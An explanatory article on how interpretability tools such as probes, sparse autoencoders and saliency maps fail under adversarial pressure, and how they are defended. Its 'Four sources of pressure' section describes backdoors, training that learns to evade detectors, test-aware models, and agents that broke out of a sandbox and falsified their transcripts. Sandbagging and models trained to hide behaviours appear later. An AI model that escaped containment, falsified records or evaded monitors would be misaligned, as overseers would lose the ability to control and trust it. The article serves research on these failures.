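# Adversaries and interpretability: how tools for reading neural networks fail under pressure and how they are defended

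## Interpretability tools and the adversaries they face

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to show what a neural network is computing. It is needed because of how these networks are built. A developer designs a training process, which uses data to set the weights, the many numbers that determine what the network does. In almost all cases, developers do not understand the resulting mechanisms, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). Interpretability tools turn those internal workings into something a person or another program can read. Engineers use them to find bugs and, increasingly, to check whether a language model is deceiving the people who rely on it.

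Adversarial machine learning studies how learned systems fail when something works against them. Its first subjects were spam filters and image classifiers. The field matters for interpretability because most interpretability tools are learned systems and can fail in the same ways. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, went further in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, calling the two subjects "inextricably connected".

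### What the tools read

A network processes an input in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another, and these intermediate numbers are the network's activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an explainer from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compares activations to brain activity, in that they carry what the model has worked out so far in a form no one can read directly. Someone who can record a model's activations and weights has white-box access to it, while someone who sees only its inputs and outputs has black-box access.

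A saliency map gives each part of an input, such as a pixel or a word, a score for how much it influenced the output. Many methods base the score on how much the output would change if that part alone changed slightly. The map explains a single decision and doesn't show how the network handles other inputs.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on activations to detect one concept, such as deception. The researcher gathers examples with and without the concept, records the activations *a* for each, and fits a set of weights *w* and an offset *b* so that

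score = sigmoid(w·a + b)

comes out near 1 when the concept is present and near 0 when it is absent. The term w·a multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the products, and the sigmoid function squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Probes are cheap to run, but they find only concepts that somebody thought to look for. They also detect correlations, as Sharkey and colleagues stress. A high score means that the activations carry a signal that goes along with deception, and the network may make no use of that signal when it deceives.

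A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, shallow network that rewrites a network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, apparently because networks represent more concepts in a layer than the layer has neurons. An SAE needs no labelled examples, since it is trained to reconstruct the activations accurately while using few features at once. A person or a language model then names each feature by studying the texts that activate it most. The reconstructions lose some information. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

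The newest tools translate activations into ordinary language. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations, using examples where the researchers already knew the answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which is trained without known answers. An NLA consists of two language models, a verbalizer that turns an activation *h* into a text *z* and a reconstructor that turns *z* back into an activation. Training reduces the squared distance between *h* and the reconstruction, on the theory that if the activation can be rebuilt from the text, the text must contain the same information. This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The researchers kept it readable by first training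 both models on summaries of text and by adding a KL penalty, a training term that penalizes a model for moving away from a reference model. The finished NLAs recover 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations, but they sometimes invent details, so the researchers read the explanations for recurring themes.

Shone and Dunlap point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) that SAEs have to learn from training text and probes from labelled examples. NLAs also learn from a body of text. This makes all three vulnerable, because what they learn holds for activations like those in their training data, and an adversary has an incentive to produce different ones.

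### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly changed on purpose so that a network gets it wrong. In the best-known case, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), a network recognises a photograph of a panda but labels it "gibbon" after a change too small to notice. The researchers moved each pixel value by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, in whichever direction raised the network's error. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the example.

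Goodfellow and colleagues traced such failures to arithmetic that even the simplest classifier shares, whereas many people had blamed the nonlinearity of deep networks. Suppose a classifier computes a score w·x over *n* inputs, with weights of average size *m*. Nudging every input by ε in the direction that raises the score increases it by ε × m × n, so the total change grows with the number of inputs even if each nudge stays tiny. With 1,000 inputs, weights of size 0.1 and nudges of 0.01, the score moves by 1. Nudges of the same size in random directions mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.03.

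A classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s made errors on 1.6 percent of ordinary images and 99 percent of images altered this way, though a person could still read the digits. The classifier computed sigmoid(w·x + b), the same formula as a probe, with pixels in place of activations. So anything that can shift many activations slightly, all in the right directions, can change a probe's score a lot. How directly it can shift them depends on what it controls.

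### Four sources of pressure

An adversary who alters inputs controls only what goes into the network, such as some pixels, a prompt, or a web page that an AI agent will read. They can't change the weights or the interpretability tool, so they can affect the activations only through the network's own computation. They may know every weight and calculate the most damaging alteration, or they may see only outputs and have to work by trial and error. Research on images kept the problem manageable by capping the size of each alteration, for instance at 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel. Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that no comparable cap makes sense for language models, because a harmful answer is unacceptable whatever text produced it.

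A supplier who alters the model has more power. This may be a firm that delivers a finished network or someone who slips documents into its training data. Either can plant a backdoor, also called a Trojan, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The buyer does not know the trigger, and ordinary tests will almost never include it by chance. A supplier who controls the weights can also check the model against every published interpretability tool before handing it over. One who controls only some of the data is less sure of success, because language models are trained in several stages and, as Rando and colleagues observe, a later stage can overwrite what an earlier one planted.

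Training can defeat an interpretability tool without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer lowers a model's reward whenever a detector fires, where a detector is any tool used to flag unwanted behaviour. A change to the weights can then earn the same extra reward by stopping the behaviour or by shifting the activations so that the detector doesn't fire. Training selects changes only by their reward, so it doesn't favour the first kind over the second. The second kind produces evasion, in which the unwanted behaviour continues unflagged. Training can also adjust every weight in the network over a great many steps, which is more than most human attackers can do. The blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* predicts that NLAs would lose their value for audits if developers rewarded models for benign-looking translations. It offers no experiment, though the mechanism requires only ordinary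 reward-based training. Rando and colleagues describe a closely related problem in the testing of defences, in which a defence that contains the same language-model judge that later grades it will get a perfect grade whatever it lets through.

Another adversary is a model that can tell it is being watched, based on what its training text contained about safety tests and monitoring and on clues in its situation. Such a model can change its answers and written reasoning, even in the middle of a task, but it is much less clear whether it can deliberately change its own activations. Anthropic used NLAs to look for this awareness. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, the translations showed signs that the model suspected a test 16 percent of the time, though it never said so. The figure was 26 percent on a standard set of coding problems and under 1 percent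 in real conversations. NLA translations can contain fabrications, and nobody can check them against what the model actually believed. However, the signs became rarer, as expected, when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the test inputs to look more realistic.

In a cruder case from July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity exercise at OpenAI broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that the evaluation group METR later examined the agents' transcripts and found that the agents had researched ways to edit or delete them, believing that a scorer would read them. About 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful, small-scale falsifications, so the agents under investigation had falsified part of the record.

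### Average case and worst case

Researchers usually report a detector's average performance. A common measure is AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random bad case above a random good one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, a detector has an AUROC of 0.99 if it ranks 99 percent of bad cases above every good case and the remaining 1 percent below every good case. Such a detector misses one in a hundred bad cases when they turn up at random, but it can miss all of them when something selects for the ones that get through.

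The difference between random and adversarial disturbances also matters in training. In a study by Goodfellow and colleagues, a network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4 percent of adversarial examples. Adversarial training, which means training a network on adversarial examples so that it resists them, reduced the error rate to 17.9 percent. Training on random noise of the same size left it at 86.2 percent with one kind of noise and 90.4 percent with another. Even after adversarial training, the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was 81.4 percent.

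Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher, has spent much of his career testing other people's defences against adversarial examples. By 2019 several hundred papers had proposed such defences, and most of these had quickly been broken, according to his *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* (2019). In a later talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he presented his field as a cautionary tale to researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. He said the field had produced some nine thousand papers in ten years but made very limited progress on one small problem that any five-year-old can solve, such as telling a cat from guacamole after a slight change to the picture.

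Carlini's example was a defence from a leading security conference. The classifier was right 92 percent of the time on ordinary images, and in the authors' own test its accuracy rose to about 100 percent under attack. This should have warned them that the attack was not working, because a working attack does not make a model more accurate. When Carlini changed one character in the test code, accuracy under attack fell to 5 percent. The authors had measured how strong their own attack was and reported the result as the strength of their defence. They already had the right method, and a computer could have run the check for them.

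The problem extends beyond weak papers. Carlini also plotted the best verified results on a standard image set and found that they rose steadily until 2020 but then hardly changed in four years. Defences for language models likewise do better in their authors' tests than in other people's. *The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 recent defences, most of which had near-zero reported attack success rates, using attacks tuned to each design. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12.

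It is debatable how far this carries over to interpretability. Carlini concedes that his field may have set itself too hard a problem by assuming an attacker who has the whole model and can change any pixel. The owner of a detector can often keep both the model and the detector private. Text also gives an attacker fewer dimensions to work in than an image does. On text, Carlini says that language models may be easier to defend, but that their defences are much harder to check. He can judge an image defence in two days, and he doubts that anyone knows how to do the same for language. Rando and colleagues describe a precedent closer to interpretability. Researchers once detected adversarial images with methods much like those now used to look for bad behaviour in a language model's activations, but newer attacks defeated the image detectors.

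Carlini argues that adversarial testing matters even to people who worry more about accidents than attackers, because it is a good way to estimate the true worst case. If someone trying to cause a failure cannot do it, chance will not do it either. This inference is only as good as the attacker's effort, so a test by the people who built the defence is weak evidence. It also applies only to chance failures, but a training process that rewards a model for not triggering a detector searches for ways to avoid it, much as an attacker does.

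### Why look inside at all

Watching what models do is not a reliable alternative to these vulnerable tools, because a deceptive model would behave correctly on a test. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms in an evaluation to appear less capable than it is. Casper made the more general point to Filan that passing a test set does not show that a network is fine, and that some problems may be almost impossible to find from outside.

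Written reasoning helps only as long as models reason in writing, and they seem to be doing less of that. Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Lindsey's team sees this as a reason to speed up work on tools that inspect activations directly.

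The argument for looking inside a model is roughly that fooling a tool that reads its computation seems harder than fooling a test. A model that behaves well only under observation has to work out whether it is being observed and keep track of what it would otherwise do, and it does both in its activations. It can fool a test just by producing the right words, but to fool the tool it would have to carry out the deception while making the computation look innocent. Henry claims only that behaving differently when watched, which defeats testing, does not *obviously* defeat reading. Even people who want more interpretability research disagree about how far to rely on this argument, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic is more hopeful than Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind.

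The idea that a model would find it harder to fool a tool that reads its activations than one that reads its outputs is so far an intuition about an ideal tool, and current tools are not ideal. In *AuditBench*, Conmy, Bowman and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with hidden behaviours, trained them not to confess, and had an AI investigator try to identify each model's behaviour. White-box tools sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with black-box tools, chiefly other language models that wrote varied prompts for the model under investigation. Because the behaviours were planted, the result is little evidence about a model with aims of its own. It does show that activations can contain information that current white-box tools are not the best way to extract. The argument for reading activations would fail altogether if ordinary pressure, such as a training run with a detector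 in its reward, were enough to move the telltale computation to where the tool does not measure it.

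## Why networks that resist attack are easier to interpret

In 2023, Casper gave four reasons for studying interpretability and adversaries together. First, networks that resist adversarial examples tend to be easier to interpret, and changes that make a network easier to interpret tend to make it harder to attack. Second, he thinks interpretability tools should guide the design of attacks, because anyone who can break a network by acting on a tool's reading has good evidence that the reading was right. Third, attacks reveal something about how a network works, which makes them useful for diagnosis. Fourth, both subjects offer a way to find failures that ordinary testing misses, such as bad behaviour that only rare inputs trigger. An engineer can search for those inputs or for the mechanism behind the behaviour. In 2020, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger discussed eleven proposals for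 building safe advanced AI, all of which called for interpretability tools or a form of adversarial training.

The link between resisting attack and being easier to interpret most needs explaining, because adversarial training only trains a network to keep giving the right answer when someone disturbs its input. The training objective includes no measure of what people can understand.

### The linear case

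In the simplest classifier, part of the answer is a matter of geometry. Suppose a classifier multiplies an input *x* by weights *w* and answers yes if the score w·x is positive and no if it is negative. The inputs with a score of exactly zero form the decision boundary. To change the answer, an attacker has to move the score by at least |w·x|. A change of length *d* moves the score by at most d × ||w||, where ||w|| is the length of *w*, and it moves it that far only if it points straight along *w*. The shortest change that reaches the boundary therefore has length

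distance = |w·x| / ||w||

A linear classifier with score *w·x* has robustness |w·x| / ||w|| at an input *x*. Its saliency map is the gradient of the score, meaning how fast the score changes with each part of the input, and this gradient is *w*. The robustness equals the length of *x* times the cosine of the angle between *x* and *w* (ignoring its sign), so it also measures how closely the input lines up with the map. So in a linear classifier, being hard to fool at an input and having a saliency map that resembles the input are the same property.

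For the input x = (2, 1), the weights w = (3, 4) give a score of 10. The length of w is 5, so the boundary is 2 away. The weights w = (4, −3) have the same length but give a score of only 5, so the boundary is 1 away. The first set of weights points about 27 degrees away from the input, and the second about 63 degrees. If the input were a two-pixel image, the map of the first weights would look more like it, and an attacker would need a change twice as large to flip the answer.

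The identity fails when the classifier adds a constant *b* to its score, because the distance becomes |w·x + b| / ||w|| while the alignment does not change. Giving the second classifier a constant of 5 moves its boundary to a distance of 2 without improving its map.

### Deep networks

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, worked out this linear case and examined how far it extends to deep networks. Most image classifiers are piecewise linear, so near any input they behave like a linear classifier plus a constant. If such a network has no constant terms in any layer, the identity still holds as long as the linear approximation is good out to the boundary. The link is weaker in real networks because they have constant terms and choose among many classes. With many classes, the distance to the boundary depends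 on the gap between the winning class and its nearest rival, but the usual saliency map shows only the winning class.

To measure how much of this relationship remained, the researchers trained 16 networks on handwritten digits. They also fine-tuned a larger network on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, at seven strengths of a penalty that makes networks more robust. In both experiments, the more robust networks had higher median alignment, though on the digits the rise levelled off. Within a single ImageNet network, however, there was no visible correlation between how hard a photograph's classification was to overturn and how well its map aligned with the photograph. The penalty also seems to have made the ImageNet networks more nearly linear, which would bring them closer to the case where the identity holds.

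The maps of robust networks look cleaner because the parts of the picture that matter to the classification reappear in them. This reflects a difference in the network rather than an improvement in the tool. The map (4, −3) describes its classifier as accurately as (3, 4) describes the other one, but it looks less like the input. Etmann and colleagues warn against equating alignment with interpretability. In a picture of a digit, for example, the background pixels are zero, so a map's alignment does not increase when it correctly gives weight to the *absence* of a stroke.

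The link between robustness and interpretability extends beyond saliency maps. Engstrom and colleagues produced pictures of what a network's internal parts respond to, and found in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) that adversarial training made it much easier to get pictures a person could describe. Casper considers this strong evidence, though he notes that they did not use the pictures for an engineering task. There is also evidence that training networks to be easier to interpret makes them more robust. Studies collected in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) found this effect from penalising large gradients, smoothing saliency maps and separating a network's features.

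A sceptic can reply that all these methods are regularisers, which push a network towards simpler functions, and that simplicity makes networks both more robust and easier to interpret without any deeper connection between the two. Casper concedes that the correlation alone can't settle this. Knowing what adversarial examples exploit might settle it.

### Patterns that people cannot see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that adversarial examples exploit patterns in the data that really do help predict the label. For years most researchers had treated them as flaws, side effects of high dimensions or of too little training data. In the paper's framework, a feature is any function *f* that turns an input into a number, scaled to average zero, and the label *y* is +1 or −1. A feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average,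 so that it helps predict the label. It is robust if that average stays positive even after an adversary has made the worst small change allowed to each input. A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary data, but an adversary can make it point to the wrong label. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a network will learn both robust and non-robust features. As the researchers put it, a tail or an ear is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive pattern.

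Their best-known experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The researchers altered each training image, too slightly for a person to notice, so that an ordinary network would assign it to a different class, and then relabelled it with that class. To a person, every label was now wrong. A picture of a dog, for example, might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these images did far better than chance on ordinary photographs with their true labels. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), which repeated the experiment, cites an accuracy of 43.7 percent from the original results, where guessing would get 10, for a version in which each class always took the label of one particular other class. In that version, a network that learned to recognise visible dogs would call them all cats, so it could only have learned to recognise real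 cats from the adversarial changes.

In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to contain, as nearly as possible, only the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on those images produced a network with good accuracy on both clean and attacked images. When they rebuilt the images around an ordinary network's features, the new network was accurate on clean images but had almost no resistance to attack. This too suggests that vulnerability comes partly from the data, not only from how networks learn from it.

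Two responses narrowed the claim. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that the adversarial changes also carry faint traces of robust features, which account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88 percent accuracy on one of the datasets. Most of the effect remains unexplained. Leakage also doesn't easily explain the results with fixed relabelling, where any faint traces of a cat would have to outweigh a clearly visible dog.

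Nakkiran's objection goes further. He looked for changes that fool one network but not ten others trained the same way from different starting points, and he found them easily. With a cap on the change to each pixel, 52.1 percent of ordinary targeted attacks also worked on a newly trained network, but only 0.8 percent of Nakkiran's did. With a cap on the total change, the figures were 82.5 and 1.7 percent. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with his examples, under the per-pixel cap, the new network learned the wrong labels, as a person would have from the same pictures. It got 2.5 percent of ordinary photographs right and assigned 75.9 percent to the shifted class.

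He also built a problem with no subtle patterns to exploit, in which a network must tell all-black images from all-white ones despite some noise and wrong labels. A simple classifier can withstand a change of 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. A deep network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels could be fooled by a change of 0.01, a vulnerability that came from overfitting alone.

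Ilyas and colleagues accepted these results and said they had never claimed that *all* adversarial examples come from useful features. They had argued that fixing the bugs in a network won't eliminate adversarial examples. They also observed that Nakkiran's examples don't transfer to other networks, and that a network trained on them doesn't learn to classify ordinary images, which fits their view that the two properties go together. The evidence from both papers suggests that bugs exist but that finding them takes a specially designed attack, while a standard attack mostly finds patterns that other networks share.

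### Superposition

Elhage and colleagues suggested another source of vulnerability in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Superposition is their name for the crowding that SAEs are meant to undo, with more features in a layer than neurons. Each feature is a direction in the space of activations, and a layer with 20 neurons has room for only 20 directions at right angles to each other. Any further features have to overlap with existing ones, so reading off one feature also picks up a little of the others:

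reading of feature j = its own activation + the sum of (activation of feature i × overlap of i with j)

On ordinary inputs few features are active at once, so the extra terms stay small, but an adversary can activate many together. If 100 features each overlap a target by 0.1, activating each of them by 0.1 raises the target's reading by 1, as much as if the target were fully present. Goodfellow and colleagues found the same effect in pixels, where many small changes to the input add up to a large change in the output.

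Elhage and colleagues showed that very small networks became more vulnerable to attack as the number of features per neuron rose. Casper objected that this was a correlation, and that a network with more features may simply give an attacker more to work with. He also doubted the measure of features per neuron because it depends on the size of the weights, which can be doubled in many networks without changing any decision. A reader replied that the toy network uses the same weights to compress its input and to rebuild it, so rescaling them would spoil the reconstruction. Casper accepted this point, but they did not settle his main objection. Huang and colleagues found in 2022 that deep, narrow networks resist attack better than shallow, wide ones. Casper had expected narrow layers to be weaker because they would have more superposition. The reader saw no reason why networks with the same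 features and the same number of neurons should differ in superposition, and Casper answered that a thin layer must carry more information per neuron.

Later experiments answer the first objection, at least in toy networks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) compressed 100 features into 20 neurons. Increasing superposition made the networks more vulnerable to attack, and adversarial training on the same data reduced superposition. In ResNet-18, a real image classifier, they could test only whether adversarial training reduces superposition. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reconstructed the activations of robust versions more accurately, which they took as a sign of less superposition. A strong attack also raised the number of active SAE features in the last layer from about 126 to 351. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026)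 cautions that such measures are only proxies for superposition and have confounds that haven't been tested.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a small classifier in which they could control how much the classes overlapped. When it had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. When they forced the classes to overlap, the successful attacks closely matched those predicted from the overlaps. Attacks also transferred between networks more often when the inputs were correlated. Networks trained on uncorrelated inputs arranged their features differently each time, and 5 percent of attacks transferred. Strong correlations forced nearly the same arrangement on every network, and 98 percent transferred. The researchers conclude that superposition is enough to create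 vulnerability but isn't necessary for it, which is consistent with Nakkiran's overfitted network.

Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition. They used SAEs to estimate how many neurons a layer would need to hold its features without overlap. Adversarial training as much as doubled this number on two-class problems and cut it by up to 60 percent on ten-class problems. It tended to increase the number of features in wider networks and reduce it in narrower ones. Having fewer features therefore can't be the general reason robust networks are easier to interpret. These results need not contradict Gorton and Lewis, whose ResNet-18 had to separate a thousand classes and perhaps had no spare capacity.

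Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to combine the two accounts. In a toy network with 30 strong features and 70 faint ones, adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 faint ones, which stood in for the non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues. But the set-up made this outcome likely, because the attack could change an input by roughly 1 while a faint feature never exceeded 0.2, so keeping the faint features would have been of little use.

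### A test on a language model

Apart from work on toy networks, the evidence so far comes from images: the work on saliency maps, the relabelling experiment and the replies to it, and the tests of superposition in trained networks. The main exception is Elimadi's *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (September 2026), which continued training GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million weights, on a billion tokens of text. One copy was trained normally. Others were trained against an adversary that disturbed the numbers representing each token, which is easier than searching for harmful changes of wording. Under attack, the performance of the most robust copy that passed the checks fell much less than that of the normal one.

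Both copies could still complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name more than 99 percent of the time. By the usual signs, the robust copy was simpler and so should have been easier to interpret. An SAE reconstructed its activations with 2.65 percent less error, and 26 percent fewer SAE features were active at the words that mattered.

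Elimadi then looked for the circuit, the set of connections that produces the behaviour. The method keeps the highest-ranked of the model's 32,491 connections, replaces the values carried by the rest with values from a sentence in which the names are swapped, and measures how much of the original behaviour remains.

| Behaviour reproduced | Connections needed, normal copy | Connections needed, robust copy |
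|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

A nearly complete account of the behaviour is much smaller in the robust copy, but a rough account is no smaller, and at 70 percent it is larger. Elimadi tried only certain sizes, roughly doubling each time, so the true gap at 95 percent could be anywhere from about 4 to 16 times. The gap appeared in every robust copy and again with a different body of training text. Still, this is one task in one small model. Robustness also lowered the score on a second task, completing a range of years, from 0.671 to 0.442.

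The result also counts against treating a clean SAE reconstruction as a sign that a computation will be easy to reverse-engineer, as researchers often do. The SAE measures favoured the robust copy throughout, but whether its circuit was smaller depended on how complete the explanation had to be.

### What this means for explanations in human terms

Casper concludes that networks learn useful features that people can't interpret, at least in vision, and that this is bad news for any approach that relies on human intuition. A complete explanation of such a network may still be possible, but it would have to include patterns that nobody has a concept for. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may miss these patterns because their eyesight is too coarse or because they can't grasp detail spread across a whole image.

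The superposition account gives more reason for optimism about interpretability. Gorton and Lewis explain the relabelling experiment by saying that adversarial changes contain interfering combinations of useful features. Each of those features might mean something to a person once a tool had separated it from the rest. If so, better dictionaries would eventually make the explanation complete. On the account of Ilyas and colleagues, even a perfect dictionary would contain some entries that people couldn't name. The experiments so far don't show which account is right, and both could be true of the same network.

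An explanation that uses only familiar concepts may leave out part of what a present-day network is doing. Ilyas and colleagues therefore warned that some methods make explanations look sensible by building in assumptions about what a sensible explanation looks like, and that this can hide features the network depends on. They argued that an explanation can be both faithful to the network and meaningful to people only if developers train the network with that in mind.

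## Why small changes to an input can change an explanation

An explanation can be faithful to a network and still change completely when the input barely changes. In the worst cases the network's answer stays the same, so a person who checks only the answer can't tell that the explanation has changed. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023), a survey of more than 50 papers, traces the first deliberate demonstration of this to *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017).

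Ghorbani and colleagues took 512 ImageNet photographs that a network classified correctly and changed each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels, too little for a person to see. They then compared saliency maps from before and after, computed in three ways. Even when the changes were random, the two maps shared less than 30 percent of their 1,000 most important pixels. Changes designed to disturb the map altered it far more. One moved the map's emphasis from a truck to a cloud above it, while the network still classified the image as "trailer truck".

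The figure for random changes overstates how different the maps would look to a viewer, because a count of the top 1,000 pixels can change when pixels with nearly equal scores swap ranks. Ghorbani and colleagues found that random noise altered small patches of a map but mostly left its overall shape alone, whereas deliberate changes did alter the overall shape.

Influence functions, which rank the training examples by how much each one affected a decision, also failed. For a network that classified pictures as roses or sunflowers, a deliberate change to a picture replaced, on average, three of the five most influential training images. In one example, the network became more confident that the picture showed a sunflower, but the training images given as the explanation were now roses.

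### Curvature

The simplest saliency map is the gradient of the network's score. If the input moves by a small step *d*, the gradient itself changes by roughly

change in gradient ≈ H·d

where *H*, the Hessian, is a table of how fast each entry of the gradient changes as each part of the input changes. It measures how sharply the score curves. A linear classifier w·x has the gradient *w* everywhere, so *H* is zero and no change to the input can alter the map.

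Suppose a network computes g(x, y) = x + 50y². Its gradient is (1, 100y). At the point (1, 0), the output is 1 and the gradient is (1, 0), so *x* has all the importance in the map. Moving *y* to 0.02 raises the output only to 1.02, but the gradient becomes (1, 2), and *y* now has two-thirds of the importance. The only nonzero entry of *H* is the one for *y*, which is 100, and 100 × 0.02 gives the change of 2 in the gradient. An attacker could also lower *x* to 0.98, which would return the output to exactly 1 and leave the gradient at (1, 2).

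Both maps are correct. At (1, 0) a tiny change in *y* has almost no effect, and at (1, 0.02) it has twice the effect of the same change in *x*. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore say that the map works correctly and that the fragility comes from the network. A doctor or an auditor can still be misled by taking the map as a general account of which inputs matter to the network's output.

The problem is worse for images because they have so many pixels. Tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a classifier's gradient, just as they can in its score. Ghorbani and colleagues found that maps for the small CIFAR-10 images were harder to disturb than maps for ImageNet photographs, as this argument predicts. They also found that the direction that most disturbs a map can be at right angles to the direction that most disturbs the classifier's answer, so an attacker can change one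 without changing the other.

The gradient can change without changing the explanation. If a network computes σ(w·x), where σ is an increasing function, its gradient is always *w* multiplied by a single number. Changing the input therefore scales every entry by the same factor, and the ranking of the pixels stays the same. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation*, count such a network as stable even though it is curved. Removing all curvature would leave a linear classifier, but on this view a defender only has to remove the curvature that changes the gradient's direction.

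Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can also choose what the new map looks like. They made imperceptible changes to a photograph of a dog until its map matched the map for a cat. Another altered photograph produced a map containing the words "this explanation was manipulated". They tried six kinds of explanation on 100 images each. The classification never changed, and the network's outputs typically changed by about a thousandth.

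They also proved a limit on such changes. If the attacker keeps the output constant, then

change in map ≤ greatest curvature × distance

The curvature here is that of the surface made up of all inputs with the same output. The gradient is always at right angles to this surface, so it can turn only as fast as the surface bends. The distance is also measured along the surface. If the surface is crumpled, two images that look identical can be far apart along it, so the map can change a lot between them.

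### Smoothing the explanation

Most image classifiers are built from ReLUs, units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input on unchanged. A ReLU's slope changes only at zero, where it jumps from 0 to 1. The slope of a whole ReLU network therefore changes only where the input to one of its units crosses zero, and an explanation map can change abruptly there.

The softplus function, ln(1 + e^(βz))/β, is a ReLU with the kink rounded off. Its curvature is never more than β/4, so a smaller β makes the curve smoother. When the input *z* goes from −0.02 to 0.02, the slope of a ReLU goes from 0 to 1, while the slope of a softplus with β = 1 only goes from 0.495 to 0.505.

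In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues put softplus units into the network only while computing the map, leaving the network unchanged for making decisions. With the softplus parameter β around 1, they could recover the original map from a manipulated image. The smoothed maps were also substantially harder to manipulate when the attacker targeted the smoothing directly. SmoothGrad, an older method that averages the gradients for many noisy copies of the input, gave similar protection. It needs one pass through the network for each copy, typically 10 to 50 in total, while the softplus method needs only one.

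Both methods can also misrepresent the network that makes the decisions. Suppose the smoothed network in the worked example has 5 in place of 50, so that it computes x + 5y². Moving from (1, 0) to (1, 0.02) then changes the gradient only to (1, 0.2), and *y* gets one-sixth of the importance instead of two-thirds. The map is much steadier, but if the network that makes the decisions still has the 50, the map understates the effect of *y* at that point by a factor of ten.

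Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input wouldn't help in this example, because the curvature is the same everywhere. The changes in gradient at copies above and below 0.02 cancel out, so the average gradient is still (1, 2). Averaging helps with kinks and ripples narrower than the noise.

Baniecki and Biecek describe an alternative that takes little computation, averaging the maps from several explanation methods. In their example, an attacker had manipulated one kind of map, and the average of three others stayed closer to the original. An attacker who knew which methods went into the average could presumably manipulate them all.

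### Training a smoother network

The mismatch between the map and the network disappears if the network itself is smooth. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) combined three methods to train a smooth network: weight decay, which penalises large weights; softplus units in place of ReLUs; and a penalty on the Hessian. Computing the Hessian exactly takes one backward pass per input value, or 3,072 passes for a CIFAR-10 image. The researchers instead estimated the Hessian's size from a single random direction, with an average error of about 6 percent.

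They then added random noise to the test images, with a spread of 2.5 percent of the brightness range, and measured the correlation between each gradient map before and after the noise. A correlation of 1 means the map didn't change.

| Training | Accuracy | Correlation of maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.8% | 0.32 |
| Weight decay | 88.6% | 0.45 |
| Weight decay and softplus | 88.8% | 0.53 |
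| Both, with a light Hessian penalty | 88.3% | 0.73 |
| Both, with a medium Hessian penalty | 87.8% | 0.83 |
| Both, with a heavy Hessian penalty | 84.7% | 0.91 |

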